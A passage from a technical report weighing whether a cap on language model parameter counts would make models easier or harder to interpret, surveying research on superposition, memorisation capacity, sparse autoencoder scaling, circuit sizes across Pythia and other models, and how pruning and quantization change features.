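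Newgas also tried a layer with as many neurons as pairs, enough for each AND to have its own neuron. Training still spread every AND over the whole layer, because this reduced the error. The extra width made the network more accurate but did not separate its circuits. If large language models behave similarly, not capping their size would not make their circuits easy to read. Developers may have to train models to have separate circuits, as they do with weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero.

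Newgas gave each input its own dimension and did not limit the weights in the readout, so only neurons were scarce. Researchers have disagreed about whether another small network, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025, computes in superposition. It has 50 neurons and must apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others would have an average loss of 0.083 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss, apparently because it computed more functions than it had neurons.

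*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues, 2026) traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the network's design. The inputs enter the network along random directions that overlap slightly, and a shortcut connection carries the overlap to the output. This has the same effect as adding a small mixture of the other inputs to each target. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. A network trained with the mixture also returned to the 0.083 baseline after further training on targets without it.

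Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then found a version that does seem to share neurons. They removed the shortcut and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, and a solution that ignored half of the inputs had about 28 times the trained network's loss. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the network output the second feature in every pair they tested.

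When trained with the usual squared error, the same network learned 50 functions and dropped the other 50. So whether a network with too few neurons mixes functions or drops some can depend on the training objective. Language models are trained with neither of these losses, so it is hard to say what a capped model would do.

The network that shared neurons was also fairly easy to describe. Once Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim knew which neurons belonged to which feature, they replaced all its weights using three numbers, and the loss rose by only 13%. It helped that they knew all 100 features in advance.

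For large language models, the evidence is indirect. Errors from interference build up over many layers, so Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up the signal between steps of a computation. A model that does this should resist small disturbances to its activations, and its response should depend on whether a disturbance points along a real feature. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) found that small disturbances had little effect, and that models were more sensitive to disturbances along single candidate features than along mixtures of two. These results are consistent with computation in superposition, but they don't show which circuits a model uses or how much those circuits overlap.

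The number of neurons and the number of weights can also vary separately. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 8 neurons to detect whether all four inputs were on in any of eight groups. Its accuracy was 78.7%. They then split each neuron in two, divided its connections between the halves, removed the smallest weights to keep the total constant, and continued training. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together and to 88.7% when the split was random, and features overlapped less. Kong and colleagues also saw gains in image classifiers but did not test transformers. If a cap counted only nonzero weights, a developer could use this method to reduce overlap between features without exceeding the cap.

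### What a parameter cap removes

Factual knowledge gives a more direct estimate of what a smaller model loses, because a fact that doesn't follow from anything else has to take up space in the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies with random details, such as birth dates and employers, and calculated from their recall how many bits the models must have stored. Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100.

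Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *How much do language models memorize?* and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on sequences of random tokens, which have no patterns to learn, and measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode the data with the model's help. They enlarged the dataset until this reduction stopped growing. The maximum reduction averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only about 9%. The models in that comparison had at most 7 million parameters.

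The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on what it has to store and how it is trained. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for transformers that memorized random labels. In each set-up studied, though, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

Suppose a cap cuts a model from 100 billion parameters to 6.25 billion. Its capacity for facts falls from 200 billion bits to 12.5 billion at 2 bits per parameter, or from 360 billion to 22.5 billion at 3.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge in total, so the smaller model could still hold most of it. It would hold less in practice, because ordinary training text contains a lot of other material. In experiments where seven eighths of the training tokens were useless, capacity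 for useful facts seen 100 times fell 20-fold. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to twofold.

Training a model on more text can't make up for a lack of storage capacity. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, then relied more on general patterns. A smaller model reaches that point with less data.

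Measurements on released models show the same limit. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts ranging from well known to very obscure. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. At a given size, newer models answered no more of the questions correctly than older ones, within measurement precision. Yet Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter on standard benchmarks doubles about every 3.5 months. Better training can fit more reasoning into the same number of weights, but it doesn't seem to fit in more obscure facts.

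A parameter cap would therefore remove rare knowledge outright, leaving researchers fewer stored facts to account for. Reasoning could keep improving under the same cap, but if developers achieved this by having each weight take part in more computations, the circuits for reasoning could become harder to separate.

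## What comparisons of small and large models show

Theory doesn't settle whether a smaller model would be easier or harder to interpret. Researchers have also compared models of different sizes directly, at first relying on impressions. Around 2017 Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher now at Anthropic, drew a curve for a talk. In it, very simple models were easy to understand and somewhat stronger ones were harder. Models stronger than those were easier because they learned concepts close to the ones people use, but the strongest were harder again because their concepts went beyond human ones. People came to call the first dip in the curve the "Valley of Confused Abstractions".

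The effect of a cap depends on where today's language models lie on the curve. A cap would keep them hard to interpret if they are still coming out of the valley, where interpretability rises with size, but would keep them interpretable if they are already on the last part, where it falls.

Olah gave the evidence for the curve, which came from image models, in a reply to the forum post *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* A classifier of handwritten digits is easy to understand with no hidden layer and very hard to understand with one. AlexNet, a much larger classifier from 2012, has quite a few neurons that people can understand, and InceptionV1, from 2014, seemed clearer still. Olah called these observations unsystematic and asked people not to take the graph too seriously.

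The effect of a cap depends on which of Olah's possible explanations are right. Weak models may be unable to express the right concept and use a mix of rough rules instead, in which case interpretability depends on ability. Larger models may look clearer because their datasets are harder and leave less room for overfitting, in which case it depends on the data. Size would matter directly if larger models store fewer features in superposition.

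Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that the curve holds for language. Tiny image models were very hard to interpret, but tiny transformers were fairly easy, and one-layer transformers were easier than large ones. Olah agreed that language models are different. He thought superposition was the main reason they are hard to interpret, because their features tend to be sparser. Another participant suggested measuring how much of a model's ability people can explain. People might explain nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little. They could explain more abilities in a larger model, but a smaller share of the total.

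Others in the wider forum debate weakly expect larger models to be harder to interpret, even after accounting for the additional abilities there are to study. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that the gap between what models do and what people understand about them may widen with scale. By contrast, one forum participant expected the larger of two equally capable models to have less superposition and be easier to interpret. These are all expectations, and the measurements are more mixed.

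### Probes, neuron labels and human judges

Researchers usually compare model sizes using the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, because these models share a design and were trained on the same text in the same order. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, tested more than 100 features in seven of them, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using probes restricted to a few neurons. If a probe can detect French from one neuron, the model has something close to a dedicated French neuron.

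On average, the larger models needed fewer neurons per feature. Some features got their own neuron only in larger models, some split into several finer features, and some hardly changed. This is evidence that entanglement falls with size, but it covers only properties that the researchers had thought of in advance.

By contrast, Bills and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, found that their method for explaining neurons worked worse on larger models, perhaps because later layers are harder to explain. They had GPT-4 write explanations for GPT-2's neurons, then predict each neuron's activity from its explanation. They scored the explanations by how well the predictions matched the actual activity.

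The two results are compatible. Researchers use a probe to find neurons that carry a known property, and an explainer to work out what property a given neuron carries. A larger model could have a cleaner neuron for French and also many more neurons whose purpose nobody can guess. A low explanation score can therefore reflect the limits of the explainer as well as entanglement, since an obscure but clean neuron would also score badly.

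In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that strongly activated a unit, then asked them which of two new images would also activate it. Across nine vision models, neither larger models nor larger datasets made the task easier. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), so the rise in interpretability that Olah noticed did not continue past it.

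### How well sparse autoencoders fit larger models

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) gives the most detailed recent numbers for one model family. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, including four Pythia sizes. Every SAE had four directions per dimension of the model's width and used at most 64 of them on any token.

In most of these models, a few enormous activations put nearly all the variation in a layer along a single direction. Within the Pythia family, that direction's share of the variation ranges from 82% in the 70-million-parameter model to 96% in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reproduces this direction almost perfectly, so its overall fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is low even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. Pythia-1.4B seems easier to reconstruct than Pythia-70M because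 its overall FVU is lower (0.009 versus 0.020). When Delisle and Tan left out the main direction, Pythia-70M had the lower FVU.

| Model | Width | SAE's FVU outside the main direction | The same for 64 PCA directions | Model's own loss | Loss added by the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 4.54 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 3.95 | 0.16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 3.19 | 0.11 |
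| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 2.97 | 0.24 |

The last column shows how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. The increase in loss shrinks over the first three model sizes and then more than doubles. With the SAE in place, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of about 3.20, nearly the same as the intact Pythia-1.4B, so the SAE removes roughly all of the larger model's advantage over one a fifth of its size.

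This result is weak evidence that small models' features are less entangled, because it probably mostly reflects how many more directions are needed to describe a larger model. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most, without looking for separate features, yet its unexplained share rose with model size almost as fast as the SAE's. On the same tokens, the SAE's error was about 35% of PCA's in the three smaller models and 38% in the largest. The likely reason is that the number of directions was fixed at 64, which is an eighth of the width of Pythia-70M but only a sixty-fourth of the width of Pythia-6.9B. A larger model spreads its activity over more directions, so 64 of them cover less of it.

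The larger SAEs also had less training relative to their size. The one for Pythia-6.9B has 64 times as many weights as the one for Pythia-70M, but both were trained on the same 5 million tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), increasing the training data from 5 million to 500 million tokens on Qwen3-8B raised the average explanation score only from 0.852 to 0.866. The share of the model's performance that the SAE preserved rose from 98.4% to 98.9%, which reduced the loss by about a third. More data would probably have narrowed the gap between the Pythia models, but it is hard to say by how much.

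Earlier work at OpenAI supports the same conclusion. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues, found that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same error when the number of active directions stays fixed. Enlarging the SAE also helped less on larger models. The paper gives a formula that predicts the error on GPT-4 from the total number of directions and the number active at once. With 64 active, the predicted error is about 0.31 for a million directions and 0.26 for 16 million, and it stays above about 0.19 however many directions are added. Doubling the number active to 128, with a million directions in total, lowers the error to 0.28, which is most of the reduction gained by increasing the total to 16 million.

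An SAE's score depends heavily on its settings. In Delisle and Tan's tests on GPT-2, doubling k lowered the FVU outside the main direction from 0.149 to 0.113, and halving k raised it to 0.183. That range is nearly half the difference between Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B.

Researchers haven't agreed on how to hold the interpretability tool constant as the model grows. In the standard SAEs that *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes for several Qwen models, the dictionary always has 16 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions, but the number active on a token stays at 50 or 100. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Gemma 3 models of five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and noted that researchers haven't agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality. Their published interpretability scores cover only the 1-billion-parameter model. He,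 Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, cover three sizes of Qwen3 but mainly analyse the smallest. The tools for a good comparison across model sizes are therefore available, but most of that comparison hasn't been done.

### Whether the features themselves get cleaner

Some of the same experiments bear more directly on entanglement. If features overlap badly, SAEs trained from different random starting points might settle on different directions. Delisle and Tan measured the share of an SAE's directions that had a close match in a second SAE trained on the same model. The share was 49% for Pythia-160M, 63% for Pythia-1.4B and 62% for Pythia-6.9B. For Gemma 2, it was 58% at both 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Within each family, larger models did about as well as smaller ones or better. This fits Liu and colleagues'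 finding that the overlap between token directions shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to a model's width.

A stricter test is whether changing a feature changes behaviour as expected. Delisle and Tan copied the values of five features from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, to see whether the model would switch between "is" and "are". With features largely unrelated to the main direction, this worked in 0% of cases for Pythia-160M, 32% for Pythia-1.4B and 65% for Gemma-2-2B, but only 4% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Across model families, the success rate did not consistently rise with size. The comparison within Pythia isn't quite fair, because the edits changed only the last token in the smallest model and every token in the others.

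A method for adding words to a model's vocabulary also tends to work better on larger models. Models often receive words in low-resource languages as many short fragments, which early layers assemble into a representation of the whole word. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) uses a model's internal activity to find such words so that a developer can add them as single tokens. Among four Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, the method generally removed more fragments in larger models, though the 4-billion-parameter model was an exception. The paper suggests that several languages compete for the same few parameters in small models, which is similar to the concern about caps. But small models also have fewer layers in which to find the assembled word, so this one result can't show whether the difference comes from competition for parameters or from having fewer layers.

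The most favourable evidence for large models is Guide Labs' finding that larger models separate human-understandable concepts more cleanly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on models with an extra module between the last layer and the output. The module represents more than 33,000 named concepts and is trained to recognise them in text. Across a thousandfold range of training compute, larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more for their output.

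This shows that interpretability can improve with scale when developers train for it. But larger models normally do better at whatever they are trained to do, and here one of the training goals was to represent concepts cleanly. The results also come from a company that sells interpretable models, and compute changed along with size. The finding suggests that a developer who trains for interpretability would lose some clarity if a cap forced it to build a smaller model, but it doesn't show how much clarity an ordinary small model loses.

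Labels are harder to compare between models than directions are. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tested whether automatic labels still fit when text changes language, script or wording. The main pattern was the same in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. But each SAE had 16,384 directions, so the largest model had the smallest dictionary relative to its width. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that choices in the labelling process account for most of the variation in automatic interpretability scores. A difference in scores between two models labelled in separate projects would therefore be very weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

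### How much there is to explain

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. These numbers don't show how many features the model has. Before this study, it was uncertain whether the method would work on anything larger than very small transformers. It worked on Sonnet, where the team found directions for landmarks, deception and errors in code, some of which responded across several languages and to images.

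In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of directions in the smallest SAE never became active, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. That leaves roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 11.7 million active directions in the same model. The number was still rising at the largest size tested, and rarer concepts got their own direction only in larger SAEs. The set of features was incomplete, and the SAEs left up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained.

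More directions don't always mean more features, either. Some features may need several dimensions, as the days of the week do if a model arranges them in a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that an SAE can use a great many directions to represent smaller and smaller pieces of such a feature, and so find far fewer features than it has directions. The paper leaves open whether this happens in practice. Until that is known, comparing the number of SAE directions for a small and a large model won't show which has more features.

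Circuit studies give clearer evidence, because a researcher can examine the same behaviour in different models. Lieberum and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, applied standard methods to the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They could still identify a small set of attention heads and feed-forward blocks that determined which letter the model chose in multiple-choice questions, but their explanation of what those heads computed was only partly right.

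The number of attention heads in the circuit that continues a repeated pattern hardly depends on model size. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports 3 to 6 heads out of 144 in GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, 11 out of 384 in Pythia-410M, and 3 out of 128 in Pythia-1B. OLMo 1B, an open model trained on far more text than Pythia, uses 3 out of 256. A larger model doesn't seem to need a larger circuit for the same simple job. It has more circuits in total only if it does more things, so a cap would reduce the number of circuits mainly by limiting what the model can do.

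Counting connections instead of heads gives a different answer. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their method tests connections by removing them one at a time, and it kept about 30% of the connections in the smallest model and about 3% in the largest. But the largest model has about 60 times as many possible connections, by a rough count from the number of layers and heads, so its circuits would contain around six times as many connections as the smallest model's.

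Some of those connections may be unnecessary. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction, they got different sets of connections that did the same job, and in every model above 70 million parameters a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The extra connections might reflect real complexity in the larger model or just a greater number of interchangeable routes. Circuit size also depends on the unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that circuits for subject–verb agreement in Gemma-2-2B are about 100 times smaller when researchers use individual neurons as units than when they use the combined outputs of feed-forward blocks, and it reports the same pattern in the 9-billion-parameter version.

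The compute needed to train interpretability tools is the only burden that clearly grows with model size. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for the Gemma 3 models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, but not for the three larger sizes. These tools replace a model's feed-forward blocks with sparse features so that researchers can trace a computation through several layers. The number of weights in such a tool grows with the square of the number of layers. A model kept small by a cap would therefore take less compute to study this way, however entangled its internal representations were.

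### Effective features per neuron

An SAE's error shows how well a tool fits a model, but the objection to caps is about crowding. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a way to measure crowding when nobody knows the true features. They train an SAE on a layer and add up each direction's activity over many inputs. Dividing by the total for all directions gives each one a share pᵢ. The number of effective features F is then

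F = e^H, where H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy of the shares. With four equally active features, F is 4. If one feature has 70% of the activity and three have 10% each, F is only about 2.6, because the weaker ones count for less. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry these features without interference. Dividing F by the actual number of neurons, N, gives the measure of superposition, ψ = F/N. A layer with two neurons would have a ψ of 2 in the first case and about 1.3 in the second.

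In toy models that compress 20 features into 5 neurons, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with values calculated directly from the weights. The team then gradually reduced the width of transformers that reverse or sort short sequences. The reversal task needed about 12 effective features, and ψ rose to 1 as the width fell from 45 dimensions towards 12. Narrowing the network further made it lose features and then fail, but ψ never went above 1. This is probably because nearly all the features in such tasks are in use on every input, so they can't share dimensions. For this kind of computation, a cap would make models less capable without making them harder to interpret.

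The main experiments tested adversarial training, in which a network also learns from inputs altered to fool it. The effect of this extra demand depended on how hard the task already was relative to the network's capacity. The number of effective features as much as doubled on a task with two classes of image, but fell by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost effective features regardless of the number of classes, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. Bereska and colleagues call the losses scarcity and the gains abundance.

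If the same holds for language models, training a capped model to do more might cause it to drop features instead of packing in more, which would reduce superposition because the width is unchanged. But that result came from small image classifiers, and making a model robust to attack is different from making it better at predicting text or writing code. The only language model in the study was Pythia-70M, so there is no larger one to compare it with. The paper gives both 5,600 and 10,000 effective features for its most crowded layer, or between 11 and 20 per dimension. The count also depends on the SAE. When the penalty that keeps activity sparse was too weak, the count kept growing as the dictionary grew, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks measured with identical settings.

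### Size, data and ability

Comparing models within one family removes many differences other than size, but not all. EleutherAI trained every Pythia model on about 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 4,300 tokens per parameter for Pythia-70M and 43 for Pythia-6.9B. If training on more tokens per parameter packs features more tightly, some of the apparent effect of size in this family is an effect of training. A developer under a parameter cap would probably also train for longer, so the small Pythia models may resemble capped models in this respect.

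Nearly all the studies compare a weak small model with a strong large one. Pythia-70M, for example, predicts text far worse than Pythia-6.9B. The studies therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if developers worked around a cap by making small models more capable. Testing that case would require training a small model on extra text until it matched a larger one in ability, then applying the same tools to both, with several settings for the dictionaries and activity budgets. None of the studies above did this.

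One pair of models in Delisle and Tan's data comes closer to testing whether fitting more ability into fewer parameters makes a model much harder for an SAE to reconstruct. Gemma-2-2B has less than half as many parameters as Pythia-6.9B, but Google trained it on about 2 trillion tokens and it does much better on standard tests of ability. Outside the main direction, the SAE left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma-2-2B and 28% in Pythia-6.9B, and it added less to the loss in Gemma (0.09 compared with 0.24). Most of that advantage disappears after allowing for width, since the SAE's error was 40% of PCA's in Gemma and 38% in Pythia. The smaller, more capable model was therefore about as easy to reconstruct as the larger one, though the two also differ in design, training text and tokenizer.

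## What pruning and quantization do to a model's features

Developers routinely shrink finished models to make them cheaper to run. They either prune a model, setting some of its weights to zero, or quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits. Comparing a model with its shrunken version avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between separately trained models, because the small version starts from what the large one learned.

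### How the methods work

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. To remove 30% of them, a developer follows three steps:

1. Rank the weights in the model's layers by absolute value.
2. Find the value that 30% of them fall below.
3. Set every weight below that value to zero.

This can remove a small weight that matters a lot because it multiplies a large input. A method called Wanda takes the inputs into account. The developer runs a sample of ordinary text through the model and records how large each input to a layer tends to be. The weight that connects input j to output i then gets the score

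score = |Wᵢⱼ| × ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall size of input j across the sample. For each output, the developer sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has a size of 0.1, while another weight is 0.1 and its input has a size of 10. Their scores are 0.05 and 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the weight of 0.1 first, and Wanda would remove the weight of 0.5.

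Round-to-nearest quantization moves each weight to the closest point on an evenly spaced grid. With b bits, the largest whole number on the grid is q = 2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1, which is 127 for 8 bits and 7 for 4 bits. The developer treats the weights that feed each output separately:

1. Divide the largest absolute weight by q to get the step size.
2. Divide every weight by the step size and round to the nearest whole number.
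3. Store the whole numbers, and multiply them by the step size when the model runs.

If the largest weight is 0.7, the step at 4 bits is 0.1, so a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0055, and the same weights become 0.231 and 0.039.

These methods all leave each layer with as many dimensions and neurons as before, so the geometric argument about packing features into fewer dimensions doesn't apply. Experiments on these models instead test whether features become harder to read when the weights that compute them are fewer (pruning) or less precise (quantization).

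### New tools or old ones

Researchers can study a shrunken model by training a new SAE on its activations. They then check how well the SAE reconstructs them and how many of its directions match those of an SAE trained on the original model. Alternatively, they can apply the original model's SAE to the shrunken model unchanged.

These tests can give opposite answers. Suppose that shrinking a model rotated all its feature directions together. The angles between the features would stay the same, so the shrunken model would be as easy to interpret as the original, and a new SAE would reconstruct its activations just as well. But the old SAE would fail, because its directions would no longer line up with the features. An old SAE's poor fit therefore shows that the model has changed, but not that it has become harder to interpret.

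Someone who has spent months labelling a full-size model's features needs to know whether the old SAE still works on the compressed version. For caps, the performance of a new SAE trained on the compressed model matters more, because a model trained under a cap has no larger original whose SAE could be reused.

### An early result from image models

*Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019), written before SAEs were in use, set out three possibilities. Pruning might make no difference to interpretability, help by clearing away clutter, or hurt by forcing the network to compress its concepts. The third is close to the objection to caps.

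They pruned ResNet-50, an image classifier, in rounds. Each round removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained the network again. To measure interpretability, they used images in which people had labelled every region by concept, such as a colour, an object or a type of scene. They compared these labels with the regions where each of 2,048 units near the end of the network was most active. A unit counted as interpretable if the overlap between its most active regions and the regions labelled with some concept was more than 5% of the area the two covered together.

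Pruning left the number of interpretable units about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained. After that the number fell gradually, along with accuracy. With 11% of the weights left, nearly 80% of the units that had been interpretable at the start still were, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. Pruning didn't make the network easier to interpret either.

Despite its age, this result is relevant to caps because the pruned networks trained with their reduced number of weights almost from the beginning, and the test didn't rely on a tool fitted to the original network. But every version had the same number of units, and Frankle and Bau point out that removing whole units might have a completely different effect.

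### New SAEs on pruned language models

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned three language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B) using two methods, magnitude pruning and Wanda. They removed up to 60% of the weights and did not retrain the models. They trained several new SAEs on a middle layer of each version. Each SAE had eight times as many directions as the layer had dimensions, and used 64 of them on each token.

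The result most relevant to size caps is the fraction of variance these new SAEs left unexplained (FVU). The table shows selected values.

| Model | Pruning | Weights removed | Perplexity | New SAE's FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | none | 0% | 64 | 0.367 |
| Gemma 3 1B | magnitude | 20% | 94 | 0.355 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 60% | 110,751 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | none | 0% | 410 | 0.409 |
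| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 30% | 489 | 0.402 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | none | 0% | 17.7 | 0.356 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda | 30% | 20.9 | 0.373 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Wanda | 50% | 53.1 | 0.376 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | magnitude | 50% | 2,583 | 0.487 |

In Gemma 3, heavy pruning lowered the FVU from 0.367 to 0.241, and Borobia and colleagues suggest that pruning simplified the activations. But the pruned model had a perplexity above 110,000 and had lost its ability to use language. Its activations were probably simpler because they no longer tracked much of the text's content, which doesn't make the model easier to understand. The rise to 0.487 in Llama is also hard to interpret because that model was badly damaged too.

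The useful comparisons involve models that pruning damaged only slightly. When Wanda removed 30% of the weights, the FVU rose by about 5% in Llama and fell by about 2% in Gemma 2. Removing 20% of Gemma 3's weights by magnitude pruning lowered it by about 3%. These changes are small and go in both directions, so there is no sign that moderate pruning makes a layer much harder for its own SAE to reconstruct. The intact Gemma 2 had an unusually high perplexity of 410, which Borobia and colleagues think may partly reflect the short passages they used. Comparisons between versions of the same model should still be informative.

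### Which features seem to survive

Borobia and colleagues counted a feature as surviving if its direction in the original model's SAE and a direction in the pruned model's SAE were each other's closest match and less than about 46 degrees apart. More features survived Wanda than magnitude pruning. With 30% of weights removed, 66.9% of features survived Wanda and 52.1% survived magnitude pruning in Gemma 3, compared with 79.4% and 21.3% in Gemma 2. In Llama with 50% removed, the figures were 71.1% and 51.1%. However, a pruned model can keep more features and still predict text less well. In Gemma 3 with 30% removed, perplexity was 822 after Wanda and 333 after magnitude pruning.

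Rare features survived much better than common ones. After magnitude pruning removed 30% of Gemma 3's weights, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived but only 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. In 11 of 17 conditions, survival fell at every step from the rarest group to the most frequent. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on weights that many features share, so pruning is more likely to disturb them. The survival of rare features would be reassuring for anyone monitoring a model for a rare but dangerous property.

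However, the method of matching features has a serious weakness. When the team trained two SAEs on the same model from different random starting points (seeds), only 1.1% to 3.9% of the directions matched. The team argues that survival rates of 50% to 80% must reflect the model because they are so far above this level. But the team used a single seed as the reference for these comparisons. If the SAEs for the original and pruned models started from the same random directions, some pairs may match because neither direction moved far during training.

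Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, raise this concern about another study, which matched SAEs from different layers of Gemma 2. They think the good matches probably depended on the fact that all those SAEs had started from the same seed.

A shared starting point could also explain why rare features seem to survive pruning. A rarely active direction gets few updates during training, so it may stay close to where it started. When Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs that started from different seeds, the least often active directions were the least likely to match, the opposite of the pattern under pruning.

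Limited training data probably accounts for part of the low agreement. The SAEs in the pruning study trained on only 1.5 million tokens, repeated many times. Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion tokens for Pythia-160M, and 42% of the directions matched across seeds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of directions that closely matched rose from 2% after training on 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million.

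A feature without a match also isn't necessarily gone. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that directions that vary between seeds tend to lie in the same small regions of activation space. Each SAE may divide those regions differently.

Borobia and colleagues also tested whether the surviving features were the ones that most affected the model's predictions. They switched off the 100 best-matched and the 100 worst-matched features one at a time and measured how much the predictions changed. The average change differed by at most 1.2% between the two groups, so they conclude that survival doesn't predict a feature's causal effect.

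This may be because the test couldn't detect a difference. The researchers replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction with one feature removed, then compared the output with that of the unedited model. Even with every feature included, the reconstruction misses more than a third of the variance. That error is present whichever feature is removed, and it could easily be larger than the effect of any single feature.

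### Old SAEs on pruned models

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) compared old and new SAEs on versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B pruned with Wanda to remove half their weights. At a middle layer of Gemma, the old SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the main activation vector and the new one explained 88.3%. The gap was wider for the output of the feed-forward block, where the old SAE explained 63.1% and the new one 75.0%. Removing a quarter of the old SAE's own weights made little difference to most of its scores.

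The new SAE was not better at everything. One test measured whether researchers could change a city's country without changing its other attributes. On the feed-forward output, the old SAE scored 0.55 and the new one 0.19. Training an SAE on the pruned model therefore doesn't guarantee a better tool, and a poor score may reflect how the researchers trained the SAE. All these scores are for the pruned model, so they show how well each SAE fits that model but not whether the model is harder to read than the original.

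Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why an old SAE copes better with some pruning methods than others. A layer multiplies its input x by a table of weights W. If pruning changes the table by ΔW, the layer's output shifts by ΔW·x. They define the perturbation energy as the average squared size of this shift:

ε² = average of ‖ΔW·x‖²

They then prove that, after pruning, the SAE's reconstruction error is at most its old error plus (1 + L) times the size of the shift in activations, where L is the largest factor by which the SAE can magnify a difference between two activations.

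Magnitude pruning keeps the weight change ΔW small but doesn't use the input x, so it can produce a large shift. Wanda accounts for the size of each input. SparseGPT is slower but also accounts for how the inputs vary together, so it should come closest to minimising ε².

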